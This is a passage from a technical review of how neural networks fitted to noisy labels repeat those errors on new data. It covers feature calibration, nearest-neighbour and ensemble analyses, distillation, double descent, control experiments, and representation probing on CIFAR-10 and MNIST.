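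$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l,j}\Big|P\big(L(x)=l, f(x)=j\big) - P\big(L(x)=l, \tilde{y}=j\big)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

As with the cats labelled "dog", this tolerance can be too wide to exclude a majority-follower. In the experiment with airplanes, a majority-follower's distance from the noisy labels is a tenth of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so the conjecture excludes a majority-follower only for noise rates between 40% and 60%. The measured errors stayed near the diagonal outside this range too, so the network followed the training labels more closely than the conjecture requires. The experiment with the random confusion matrix is by far the strongest of these tests of the conjecture as stated, because a majority-follower would be 50% away from the noisy labels.

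Feature calibration also applies when nobody has added noise. AlexNet, an early image network, identifies only 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, but it separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of dogs as terriers, although it is often wrong about which ones. A ResNet-50 trained to predict whether faces in celebrity photographs were labelled attractive was right only about 80% of the time. But among faces with attributes such as heavy make-up, it classified about the same share as attractive as the labels did, even though it had received no labels for these attributes.

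The coarsest feature puts all inputs in one group, so the conjecture predicts only that each label occurs at the right overall rate. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest. The networks and kernel methods had test errors of 9% to 41%, yet their answers roughly matched the class proportions. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar result for ordinary CIFAR-10 with up to 50% of labels wrong. At every noise rate, the network's 10,000 test answers were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. This is weak evidence for sampling, because a network that ignored the noise and always gave the true label would also spread its answers evenly.

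The conjecture covers "natural" distributions and families of interpolating models, but Nakkiran and Bansal do not define "natural." Some of their kernel results also deviate from the prediction.

### Why a nearest neighbour repeats the errors

The conjecture has a short proof for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Let $x$ be a new image of a cat, $\hat{x}$ the most similar training image and $\hat{y}$ its training label. The classifier outputs $\hat{y}$.

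1. The new image and its neighbour are almost always in the same group. If the stored labels were group names, the rule would answer $L(\hat{x})$, and for a distinguishable feature this is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Replacing $L(x)$ with $L(\hat{x})$ therefore changes the joint distribution of group and answer by at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The neighbour is nearly a typical image. The proof assumes that picking a random new image and taking its nearest neighbour gives almost the same distribution as picking an image at random, to within a small distance $\delta$.
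3. The search for the neighbour uses only the pictures and never the labels. The label $\hat{y}$ is therefore an ordinary noisy label for $\hat{x}$, and the pair of $L(\hat{x})$ and $\hat{y}$ is within $\delta$ of a random group and its noisy label.

The total distance is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The proof needs no assumption about the number of pixels or how smoothly the labels vary. But the assumption in step 2 can fail if the search picks some kinds of image much more often than they occur.

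The argument breaks down when $k$ neighbours vote, because the answer is no longer the label of one training image. If all the neighbours are cats and each has a chance $p$ of being labelled "dog", the vote comes out as "dog" with probability

$$\beta_k = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

for odd $k$. Nikolaou uses this formula to describe how a neighbour rule changes as $k$ grows:

| Number of votes | New cats classified as "dog", p = 30% | New cats classified as "dog", p = 60% |
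|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

As the number of votes grows, the sampler gradually shifts towards predicting the majority label. The voting causes this shift, not the number of neighbours, since a rule that finds $k$ neighbours but copies the label of one at random still satisfies the conjecture.

Nakkiran and Bansal take the proof as a sign that neural networks also behave locally, labeling each new image based on a few similar training images, but they do not prove that networks work this way. The network would have to learn its own measure of similarity, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to tell whether an image shows a cat.

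### Interpolation alone does not produce a sampler

The random forest in Nikolaou's comparison fitted its wrong labels but hardly repeated them on new inputs. Nikolaou also constructed a classifier for the same artificial task that shows this even more clearly. It stores all its training examples and returns the stored label for any input that matches one of them. For any other input, it returns the majority label among the training examples with the same value of the one informative feature. It reproduces almost every wrong label in the training set, but its error on new inputs was only 0.1 percentage points above the minimum. Nikolaou also proves that this excess error disappears as the training set grows, if new inputs almost never match old ones.

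A neural network can in principle do the same thing. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, describe a network whose output is constant except for extremely narrow spikes at the training points that have the other label. For the cats, such a network would be wrong only on images almost identical to one of the 1,500 mislabelled ones. So whether a real network samples must depend on which of the many possible fits its training produces.

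Kaplun and colleagues prove that a preference for small weights is enough to exclude the spikes in one case. The input is a single number, the labels are +1 and −1, and the network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Among the networks that fit every label, the one with the smallest weights joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. A line from +1 to −1 crosses zero halfway, so any new point between two training points receives the label of the nearer one. This network is therefore a nearest-neighbour rule, which makes it a sampler as long as the label probabilities change gradually. They leave networks with more than one input to future work.

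More recent theory covers other interpolating methods but does not settle the case of deep image classifiers. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that the more local versions of the distance-weighted vote that Barzilai and colleagues studied behave much like a vote of a fixed number of neighbours. If that number is 3 or 5, the table suggests an error rate between those of a sampler and a majority-follower. *Deep lifts* (2026) analyses networks drawn at random, without gradient descent, in a regression task where an adversary has corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the labels. Over a wide range of sample sizes, its upper bound on the error is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$ times the width of the network. A sampler and a much better classifier could both satisfy this bound.

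### Training time and regularisation

Feature calibration applies only to networks that have fitted all their labels, but the test errors appear gradually as the network fits the noise. Nakkiran and Bansal trained one WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with labels corrupted by a random confusion matrix and recorded its predictions on training and test images at several points in training. Early on, the network had not fitted the wrong labels and did not make the corresponding errors on test images. Those errors appeared as it fitted more of the noise, and its confusion matrices on training and test images stayed close throughout.

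This suggests a more general conjecture, which compares the network's answers on training images $x_i$ with its answers on new images $x$:

$$\big(L(x_i), f(x_i)\big) \approx \big(L(x), f(x)\big)$$

In the running example, a network that has fitted half of the wrong labels classifies 15% of training cats as dogs. Under the conjecture, it should also classify about 15% of new cats as dogs. If it stored the wrong labels as isolated exceptions, the share would rise to 30% on training cats and stay near zero on new ones. If an experimenter plots one share against the other over many epochs, points near the diagonal would support the conjecture. Points from the first epochs are weak evidence because both shares are then close to zero, as they would be for a network that never fits the noise.

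Nakkiran and Bansal leave open which groups the general conjecture covers. For a network whose training is stopped early, for instance, it is unclear whether the network must be able to recognise the groups when training stops or only after full training.

Regularisation has a similar effect to stopping early. Nakkiran and Bansal tested it on MNIST with a kernel method, which has the advantage that the fit has an exact formula. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between training images and $Y$ the table of training labels. The method solves

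$$\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$$

and classifies a new image by adding up the coefficients $\alpha$ of the training images, weighted by their similarity to it. The penalty $\lambda$ controls how closely the method fits the labels. If a pattern in the labels corresponds to an eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $K$, the fit retains the fraction $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$ of it. A pattern that many similar images share has a large eigenvalue and survives almost whole, while a difference between one image and its close neighbours has a small eigenvalue and largely disappears.

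With $\lambda = 0$, the method fitted every wrong label and repeated the errors on test digits. As $\lambda$ increased, it fitted fewer wrong labels and made fewer of the corresponding test errors, and the training and test matrices again remained close. The more heavily regularised classifiers behaved more like a majority-follower. A developer who wants to avoid these errors should therefore keep the network from fitting the wrong labels, as far as is possible while still fitting the correct ones.

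"After many epochs" is too vague a description for this test, because weight penalties, random changes to the images and stopping training early can all leave part of the noise unfitted. Every test result should include the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduces, since a low error rate on new cats means something different when the network has fitted 20% of the noise than when it has fitted 100%.

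### Ensembles move back towards the majority label

Ensembles of interpolating networks are an important exception to feature calibration. An ensemble combines several trained networks and outputs their most common answer. Suppose each network has a 30% chance of classifying a given cat as a dog, independently of the others. A majority vote of 15 networks then misclassifies the cat 5% of the time, as does a vote of 15 neighbours. Random forests average out the errors of their individual trees for the same reason.

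Voting removes only the errors that differ from network to network. Nikolaou proves that the ensemble keeps its members' most frequent answer, right or wrong. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog", a larger ensemble will classify more cats as dogs.

The calculation also depends on whether different networks make errors on different cats. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this on MNIST with 40% of the zeros relabelled as ones. They trained 100 kernel classifiers, each on 5,000 random digits with fresh label noise, and compared the distribution of the 100 answers for each test digit with the true label probabilities. The average total variation distance was about 0.036, which they take as preliminary support for independent errors. But only about a tenth of the test digits are zeros. If every classifier had answered "zero" for every zero, the distance would have been 0.4 on the zeros and 0 on the other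 digits, or about 0.04 on average. An average over the zeros alone would be a much better test.

They also found that two networks trained on separate halves or smaller parts of a data set agreed with each other about as often as each matched the test labels. Samplers with independent errors would do the same. Two such samplers would agree on 58% of the cats in the running example, and each would match 58% of the cats' noisy labels. Two majority-followers would agree on every cat but match only 70% of the noisy labels.

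Nikolaou shows that for the nearest-neighbour rule, disagreement between two copies equals the error on noisy labels once the training set is large enough, whereas for any method that approaches the lowest possible error, the disagreement goes to zero and the noisy error does not. On the artificial task, two nearest-neighbour classifiers disagreed on 30% of inputs and had a noisy error of 27%, while two random forests disagreed on 1.4% and had a noisy error of 15.4%. An experimenter can therefore use disagreement to look for sampling without test labels, but only as an average over inputs. With one kernel method on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement and accuracy differed by 13 percentage points on a typical image but by only 0.8 points over the whole test set, because differences in opposite directions largely cancelled.

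### Training a better network on a sampler's answers

Knowledge distillation trains a student network on the answers of one or more teacher networks. Kaplun and colleagues show that a sampler can be a good teacher even if it classifies many cats as dogs, because its most frequent answer within each kind of image is still right.

They begin by showing that sampling can need much less data than classifying well. If a single input's label is right 51% of the time and wrong 49% of the time, a sampler needs only one example, because repeating the label it saw gives the wrong label 49% of the time. Finding out which label is more common takes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples, where $\gamma$ is the difference between the two probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.02$, that is thousands.

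A vote of many samplers recovers the more common label. For tasks with two labels, Kaplun and colleagues prove that the vote's expected clean error is at most $\epsilon$ if each sampler has enough training data and the number of samplers is at least

$$\frac{16\,\ln(3/\epsilon)}{\gamma^2}$$

When 20% of the labels are wrong, $\gamma$ is 0.6, and guaranteeing 5% error takes about 180 networks. The networks' vote can then label a large collection of new images to train a student network. The student learns from many more images than the teachers had, so it is less able to memorise them. After training, only the student has to run.

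Labelling each image with every teacher takes a lot of computation. Kaplun and colleagues therefore also try labelling each image with just one teacher, chosen at random for that image. The student's training labels are then as noisy as the original ones, but there are many more of them. This version also has a guarantee, although it requires more unlabelled images.

For their experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% class-correlated noise, for example with 20% of cats labelled "dog". The students trained on CIFAR-5m, a collection of about five million similar images. Clean test accuracy was as follows:

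| Network | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single teacher | 81.3% |
| Vote of 10 teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of 10 teachers, one chosen at random per image | 90.0% |
| Student of 10 teachers, majority vote per image | 90.2% |

The single teacher's accuracy is close to the 80% expected from a sampler that makes no other mistakes. Ten networks are far fewer than the theory requires, yet their vote removed much of the noise, though not all of it. A reference run with ten teachers trained on clean labels reached 93.4%. If each teacher erred independently on 20% of images, a vote of ten would repeat the wrong label only about 2% of the time, so the gap of 5.6 points suggests that the teachers shared some of their errors. This is plausible because they trained on overlapping data, or on the same data with different starting weights, rather than on separate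 samples as in the theory.

The result for the student of a single teacher is perhaps the most informative for this test. No vote corrected its labels, but it was still 5.5 points more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher's errors had all fallen on cats with an easily recognisable feature, the student could have learned that feature and repeated the errors. Its higher accuracy suggests that many of the errors were effectively random for the student, as they should be when an experimenter picks the mislabelled cats at random.

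Nakkiran and Bansal had found something similar without adding noise. A student trained on a teacher's answers did about as well as one trained on the same number of true labels, as long as it had at most half as many examples as the teacher. With more examples, the student trained on the teacher's answers did worse than the one trained on true labels.

### Epoch-wise double descent

The results so far suggest that a network's error on new images rises as it fits the noise and then levels off. Under some conditions, however, this error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, and label noise makes it more pronounced.

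Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed three networks of different sizes for an unusually long time. They used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer before, and CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform noise. In the largest one, training had three phases:

- From epoch 1 to about 100, the network fitted only the correctly labelled images, and the test loss fell.
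- From about 100 to 7,000, it fitted the wrong labels, and the test loss rose.
- From about 7,000 to 100,000, the test loss fell again, although the network had already fitted the wrong labels well.

The two smaller networks eventually fitted both kinds of label just as well, but their test loss never fell a second time, even after a million epochs. Fitting all the noise is therefore not enough to cause the second fall. Kubo and colleagues also compared the network's average internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In the layers near the output, the two averages grew apart as the network fitted the noise. In the largest network, activity for correctly classified test images stayed close to that for correctly labelled training images, which suggests that the network treats wrongly labelled images partly separately.

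They describe the final state as benign overfitting, meaning the network fits wrong labels and still does well on new data. The test loss is weak evidence for this, because it can fall when a network makes the same errors but assigns lower probability to its wrong answers. The confusion matrix would show whether the errors had disappeared.

Explanations of the second fall differ in emphasis. *Forget Me Not* (2025) finds that test accuracy dips while the network memorises wrong labels. Late in training, most of the examples it is still memorising are difficult but correctly labelled, and memorising them raises accuracy again. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates a network's internal features from the final step that turns them into an answer. A simple classifier trained on those features did better on clean labels than the network's own output, so the features contained information about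 the true class that was missing from the output. The features became worse during the dip, and wrong labels dominated the updates to the final step during the recovery. The double descent disappeared when there was no label noise.

Feature calibration limits how far a second fall in test error can go. With 30% uniform noise, a network that has fitted every label and behaves as a sampler has a clean test error of about 30% or more, which can fall towards 30% as the network learns the difficult examples. An error well below 30% would mean that the network was moving from sampling towards the majority label. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports that the second fall does not take test error below its first minimum. This is consistent with a network that mostly ignored the noise at first and later fitted it, but also with one that returned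 part of the way to the majority label. The large networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, which did best on new images after fitting every random label, are harder to reconcile with sampling.

The same rise and fall can occur across networks of different sizes. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained networks of many widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. Test error peaked at an intermediate width, and the peak was higher with more noise. They also compared the internal features of separately trained networks by checking whether images close together in one network were also close together in another. In very wide networks, the features before the output layer were nearly equivalent, whether the labels were clean or moderately noisy. But with noisy labels, the outputs did not match, even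 between networks trained on the same wrong labels from different starting weights.

This is roughly what we would expect from samplers whose errors depend partly on chance differences in training, and it may explain why voting over networks with different starting weights helps. It also suggests that the error pattern mainly affects the last step and leaves intact most of what the network has learned about the images. But Umar and colleagues and Kubo and colleagues both used uniform noise, so neither experiment shows whether errors with a consistent direction, such as cats labelled "dog", fade in the same way.

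An experimenter who trains past interpolation should therefore track the cat-to-dog rate separately from total test error. *Forget Me Not* uses a suitable measure, the share of test images that a network classified correctly at an earlier epoch but gets wrong at the end. If a network changes from a majority-follower into a sampler, this share should approach 30% among cats. Total error could still drop from 8% to 5% because the network makes fewer ordinary mistakes, even though cats classified as dogs account for 3 of those 5 points.

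## Ruling out other explanations of the result

Suppose a network trained on the cats labelled "dog" classifies 33% of new cats as dogs. The wrong labels may have caused this, but networks confuse some cats with dogs even without wrong labels, this one trained on fewer correctly labelled cats than usual, and the result may be due to chance. If the rate is only 5%, the network may have resisted the wrong labels, or it may have been unable to distinguish the animals that had them. Extra training runs can separate these explanations.

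### The control runs

| Control run | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| All labels correct | The network confuses cats with dogs anyway |
| The same share of cats mislabelled, but with wrong labels drawn evenly from the other nine classes | Any wrong labels on cats would have this effect |
| The 1,500 mislabelled cats left out | The network had too few correctly labelled cats |
| The same run with other random seeds | The result is an accident of one run |
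| Labels that name the affected group | The network could not have followed the pattern |

The run with correct labels gives the baseline, but subtracting it from the noisy result is a mistake. Suppose that after training on correct labels the network classifies 90% of new cats as cats and 6% as dogs. If it then learns to label 30% of the cats it recognises as dogs, the expected rate is

$$0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.33$$

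Subtracting the baseline of 6% leaves 27%, which looks like a shortfall even though the network has followed the pattern exactly.

With uniform noise, each wrong label goes to 3.3% of the cats, so the same calculation gives 0.90 × 0.033 + 0.06, or 9%. A result of 33% under one kind of noise and 9% under the other shows that it matters which wrong label the cats get, not just how many are mislabeled. Both kinds of noise should mislabel the same fraction of cats. Uniform noise on 3% of the whole training set would match the overall rate, but it would mislabel only about 150 cats.

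Training without the mislabelled cats shows how much of the effect comes from having 3,500 correctly labelled cats instead of 5,000. The noisy training set also has 6,500 images labelled "dog", and an experimenter can match that count without wrong labels by adding 1,500 copies of real dogs. Dilution adds noisy examples and keeps all the correct ones, so the original data set already serves as the control without mislabelled images.

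*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* includes a similar comparison for 22 combinations of noisy image data and network. Removing the examples that its method flagged as mislabelled and then retraining raised test accuracy by 11.6 points on average, and by up to 47 points. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by two points at most. This suggests that the wrong labels had lowered accuracy in these experiments, and that the size of the training set had little effect.

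A random seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as the starting weights, the order of the images and the choice of cats to mislabel. Varying these separately is better, because each could cause a different kind of chance result. Some variation is unavoidable, since with 1,000 test cats and a true rate of 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The answer for any single cat is even weaker evidence. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that for some networks, changing only the starting weights makes the answers to one image vary roughly in the proportions of the noisy labels.

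The number of seeds needed depends on the experiment. Bai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 superclasses five times for each kind of noise, and the standard deviation of the best test accuracy was at most half a percentage point. In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) trained a small network 80 times on pictures of coloured shapes and tested it on combinations of colour and shape missing from the training set. Accuracy on those combinations ranged from below 10% to above 90% depending on the starting weights, so one run could have led to a very different conclusion from another.

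### Could the network have followed the pattern?

Nakkiran and Bansal's animal-and-object experiment shows why the last control in the table matters. With 30% of cats labeled "object", a convolutional network made errors only on cats, but a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units also made errors on other classes. The fully connected network could separate animals from objects fairly well, with an error of about 8%, but it could not reliably tell a cat from a dog. After training on the ten true CIFAR-10 classes, it got about 37% of test images wrong, compared with about 4% for the convolutional network.

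A sampler that recognises animals but cannot tell them apart would classify 5% of every kind of animal as objects, because 1,500 of the 30,000 animals in the training set carry the label "object". It would repeat the same number of errors but spread them over six classes. An experimenter who looked only at the cats would see the error rate fall from 30% to 5% and might wrongly conclude that the fully connected network was more robust.

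The control is to train the same kind of network on the same images for the same time, with labels that say "cat" or "not cat". If it recognises only 60% of new cats, the prediction for the noisy run should change. A network that behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule would label 60% of new cats by matching them to a stored cat, and 30% of those labels would be wrong, so about 18% of new cats would be mislabelled for this reason. A measured rate of 18% would then be a sign of sampling, while the same rate in a network that recognises nearly every cat would suggest some resistance to the noise.

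The control has a weakness, because a network that can learn to recognise a group may not do so when it is trained to predict something else. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal outputs to see which of the three properties it could recover. The property a network was trained to classify became easier to recover than in an untrained network. The other two usually became harder to recover, though the classifier still did better than chance. Besides training a separate cat recogniser, it is therefore worth fitting a linear classifier for "cat" to the internal outputs of the network trained on the noisy labels.

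### Architecture and noise

The fully connected network is an example of a more general relation between a network's structure and the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, propose that a network is more robust when its structure suits the true function, and less robust when its structure suits the noise. To make "suits" precise, they divide the network into modules $N_j$ and the function into matching parts $f_j$, and define

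$$\text{Alignment} = \max_j M(f_j, N_j)$$

where $M$ is the number of examples that a module needs to learn its part to a given accuracy. A small number means a good fit. For photographs, the exact number is hard to calculate, so in practice they compare how many examples two networks need to reach the same accuracy.

They also measure robustness in an unusual way. They use a small set of true labels to fit a linear model to the network's internal representation (the numbers that one of its later layers produces for an image). The linear model's accuracy on new images shows what the representation contains, even if the network's own answers are poor.

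To vary the fit between network and noise, Li and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 in which the true label had nothing to do with the object in the picture. They coloured one pixel pink near the corner of each image, and its position determined the label. The wrong labels were the ordinary CIFAR-10 classes. Both kinds of network could learn the pixel rule perfectly, but the fully connected one needed far fewer examples. The convolutional network was better suited to the noise, because recognising objects is what such networks do well. After ordinary training, the test accuracies were:

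| Share of labels replaced by the object's class | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |

At 75% label noise, a network that recognises the objects gets a consistent wrong label for each kind of object, while a network that detects only the pixel gets something much more like uniform noise. If pixel position and object are unrelated, about 32% of the images with a given pixel position have the true label and about 7.5% have each of the other labels, so the true label is still the most common. The fully connected network's robustness is therefore partly due to its being bad at recognising objects, as well as good at detecting the pixel.

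Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by connections. The true label was the largest number stored at any point, and the wrong label was the largest number of connections at any point. In two networks whose structure suited the true label, refitting the final step on true labels reduced the test error by factors of about 10 and 1,000. Refitting hardly helped a third network, whose structure suited counting connections.

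They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a well-suited network still learns a representation from which a linear model can predict the true labels, provided that the true labels are a linear function of some set of features and the noise depends only on those features. Class-correlated noise, such as labelling cats "dog", roughly fits these conditions, since both the true labels and the errors depend only on the class. A network can therefore give many wrong answers about cats while its representation of cats remains good.

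### Damage to the output layer and to the representation

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer that turns the representation into a score for each label. To find out whether the noise damaged this layer or the representation, an experimenter can freeze the earlier layers, replace the last one, and train only the new layer on true labels. If accuracy recovers, the representation still contained enough information about the true class, and the old output layer caused the errors. If accuracy stays low, the representation has lost that information, at least in a form that a linear layer can use.

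Bai and colleagues did this on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with four kinds of noise, each making 20% of the labels wrong. The noise lowered accuracy, and the last column gives the share of that loss that retraining recovered.

| Training labels | Best accuracy of the original network | After retraining the last layer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.2% | 85.3% | – |
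| Uniform noise | 72.3% | 73.4% | 9% |
| Instance-dependent noise | 72.4% | 76.5% | 32% |
| Pair flips | 73.4% | 78.8% | 46% |
| Subgroup noise | 68.5% | 81.7% | 79% |

Subgroup noise harmed the network's answers the most and its representation the least. When every whale is labeled "fish", the network can still place whales near the other aquatic mammals, and the last layer then assigns that region to "fish". Uniform noise gives similar images many different labels, so the network has to separate them one by one, which seems to disturb the representation much more.

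The figures probably understate the damage to the output layer. The first column gives the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, while the representations come from networks trained for 300 epochs. Under uniform noise, a network is usually less accurate after 300 epochs than at its peak, so the repair would look larger if measured from epoch 300. A stricter comparison would take both numbers from the same epoch.

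In a more extreme example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with DivideMix, a method that treats examples with doubtful labels as unlabeled. When 80% of the labels in each class were changed to the next class, test accuracy was 0.2%, below the 1% expected from guessing. But a linear model fitted to the same network's representation with a small set of true labels reached 76.1%. The network could evidently tell the classes apart, and it gave almost every image the next class's label because that was the most common label for the image's class in the training data.

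A network can therefore learn both the intended features and the error pattern, which its accuracy alone will not show. However, the repair uses true labels that were not available in the original training. To find out how much these labels contribute, an experimenter can also retrain the last layer on the noisy labels, and fit a last layer to an untrained network of the same design.

### What networks retain after memorising wrong labels

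Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to recover the true classes from a network's internal layers without using any true labels. They trained networks on uniform label noise until most of the networks had fitted nearly every label. For each label, they found the main directions in which a layer's outputs varied across all the training images with that label, including the wrongly labeled ones. They then assigned each new image to the label whose directions were closest to the layer's output for that image.

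With 72% of the labels wrong, a fully connected network classified 34% of clean MNIST test digits correctly, while this method classified over 80% correctly using the network's later layers. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were about 25% and 75%. But for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 18% of the labels wrong, no layer did better than the network itself.

High accuracy from an internal layer does not prove that training put the information there. In a second paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied the method throughout training, starting with the random initial weights. With those weights, it already did much better than chance. In the earliest layers of the ResNet-18 with heavy noise, it was more accurate than the network itself would be at any point in training. In the first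 layer, its accuracy hardly changed during training. The method was using information already present in the images, which the network had neither learned nor lost.

In most of the other networks, the method's accuracy rose with the network's own accuracy early in training. Both then fell as the network fitted the noise, but accuracy at the best layers fell much less. This is better evidence that the network learned useful features and kept them.

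The same paper tests whether the network could use this information. Ketha and Ramaswamy reduced each label's training images to a single direction in the last hidden layer, then replaced the output layer's weights with those directions. In most cases this improved accuracy late in training, without further training or true labels. ResNet-18 was again the exception, and with lower noise the edited network was worse than the original.

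An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same noisy labels usually recovered less, and in some layers its accuracy fell along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that it overfits the wrong labels. A negative result from one method of reading a layer is therefore not conclusive, because another method may succeed.

These results are for uniform noise, and the method should be less reliable when one class is systematically mislabelled as another. In the running example, 1,500 of the 6,500 images labelled "dog" (23%) are cats, and the main direction for "dog" might still represent dogs. The method cannot work when a whole subgroup has the same wrong label, as the landed airplanes did.

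A network can also retain different information about a mislabelled training image than about the class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* examined pretrained image networks after they had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels. For each mislabelled image, it excluded the labelled class and found which remaining class had typical features closest to the image's own. This was the true class for at most 8% of the mislabelled images, and on CIFAR-10 the share was below chance. Fitting the wrong labels had moved the images' features away from those of their true classes.

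The true class was still visible in each image's gradient. The method discards the gradient's size, which shrinks once the network has fitted the label, and keeps its distribution over the parameters. It then relabels the image as another class and checks whether the distribution looks more typical of that class. On human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which were wrong, a score based on these distributions ranked a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one 94–96% of the time, compared with 73–76% for the training loss.

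This seems to conflict with plots by Bai and colleagues, which show mislabelled images close to their true classes even after long training. The difference may come from the noise. If all whales are labelled "fish", the last layer can handle them as a group. If only one cat among many similar ones is mislabelled, the network has to move that image away from the rest. So the features of memorised training images are a poor guide to how the network represents new images.

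Memorised errors can also coexist with correct calculation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer language model to add four-digit numbers, giving it wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. The model learned nearly all of the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. For the sums with memorised wrong answers, they read out the leading digit of the answer from the second layer and got the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The final layer gave the memorised digit almost every time.

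In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. Removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state also made it worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, although it could in principle have stored those without identifying the mentor. The memorised answers therefore seem to depend partly on the correct calculation. But the wrong answers followed no pattern, so the model had no rule to learn from them and apply to new questions.

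### Wrong labels that carry real features

All of these controls assume that wrong labels contain no useful information. A 2019 exchange in the journal Distill shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

This line of research began with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues. An adversarial example is an image with a very small change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks only on such images, labelled with those wrong answers, and found that the new networks did much better than chance on ordinary images with true labels.

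Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the small changes were unnecessary. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%.
2. Relabel all 50,000 training images with this network's answers.
3. Discard every image that the network got right, which leaves 18,768 images, all with wrong labels.
4. Train a new ResNet-18 from scratch on these images alone, for 50 epochs.

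The new network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly, even though every image in its training set had the wrong label. A network that recognised the ten classes and gave each one its most common training label would have scored 0%.

Wallace explains the result as a form of distillation, with the first network as the teacher. That network's wrong answers carried information about how it classified images. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits.

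In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept the experiments but dispute that these offer a rival explanation. Their own results held when the second network had a different architecture from the first, so it could not have copied the first one's weights. They argue that it must have learned features from the first network, as they originally claimed. They give the example of a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse in a green field "frog". Although that label is wrong, a new network trained on the image learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs.

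They also argue that a second network will not recover the first from just any large set of its answers. A few examples can determine a linear classifier, but deep networks are far more flexible. They cite a data set built by Preetum Nakkiran in which the wrong labels matched a trained network's answers, yet training on them did not recover that network's way of classifying.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the effect. Some wrong labels teach a network something true, so in a label-noise test, a network with high accuracy on clean test data may have learned from the errors rather than ignored them. The risk is greatest when the wrong labels come from a trained network, as in many methods of generating instance-dependent noise.

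Shuffling the noisy labels among the images within each true class is a further control that would expose the problem. The shuffle leaves the transition matrix unchanged, but the labels no longer depend on anything in an image except its class. If the result persists after the shuffle, the class-level pattern is enough to explain it. In Wallace's experiment, accuracy should drop sharply, because all the useful information was in which wrong label each image received.

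Wrong labels can even improve a representation. Abramov used pictures with three shapes and four colours, and gave each combination a single label such as "red-circle". Two of the twelve combinations were missing from the training set. Some of the networks also trained on extra copies of the images with wrong labels that shared a word with the right one, such as a red circle labelled "red-triangle". Abramov then retrained the last layer of each network with labels that gave partial credit for a shared colour or shape, and tested it on the missing combinations:

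| Wrong labels in the original training | Accuracy, first missing pair | Accuracy, second missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 41% |
| Sharing a colour or shape with the true label | 91% | 61% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 61% | 43% |

Labelling a red circle "red-triangle" gets the shape wrong but the colour right, so the label still helps the network to separate colour from shape. The comparison between structured and uniform errors is more convincing than the comparison with no errors, because the networks with structured errors trained for 200 epochs and those with no errors trained for only 50. The study is small and uses simple pictures, but it shows why uniform noise at the same rate is a necessary control.

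Whether a label is wrong depends on the definition of the class, and the network has only the labels. An experimenter who wants to call a learned pattern an error needs a separate source of true labels, and should count the pattern's helpful and harmful effects separately. In the example with the green background, the experimenter would record both how many frogs on grass the network classifies correctly and how many horses it classifies as frogs.

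### Planted cues and feature strength

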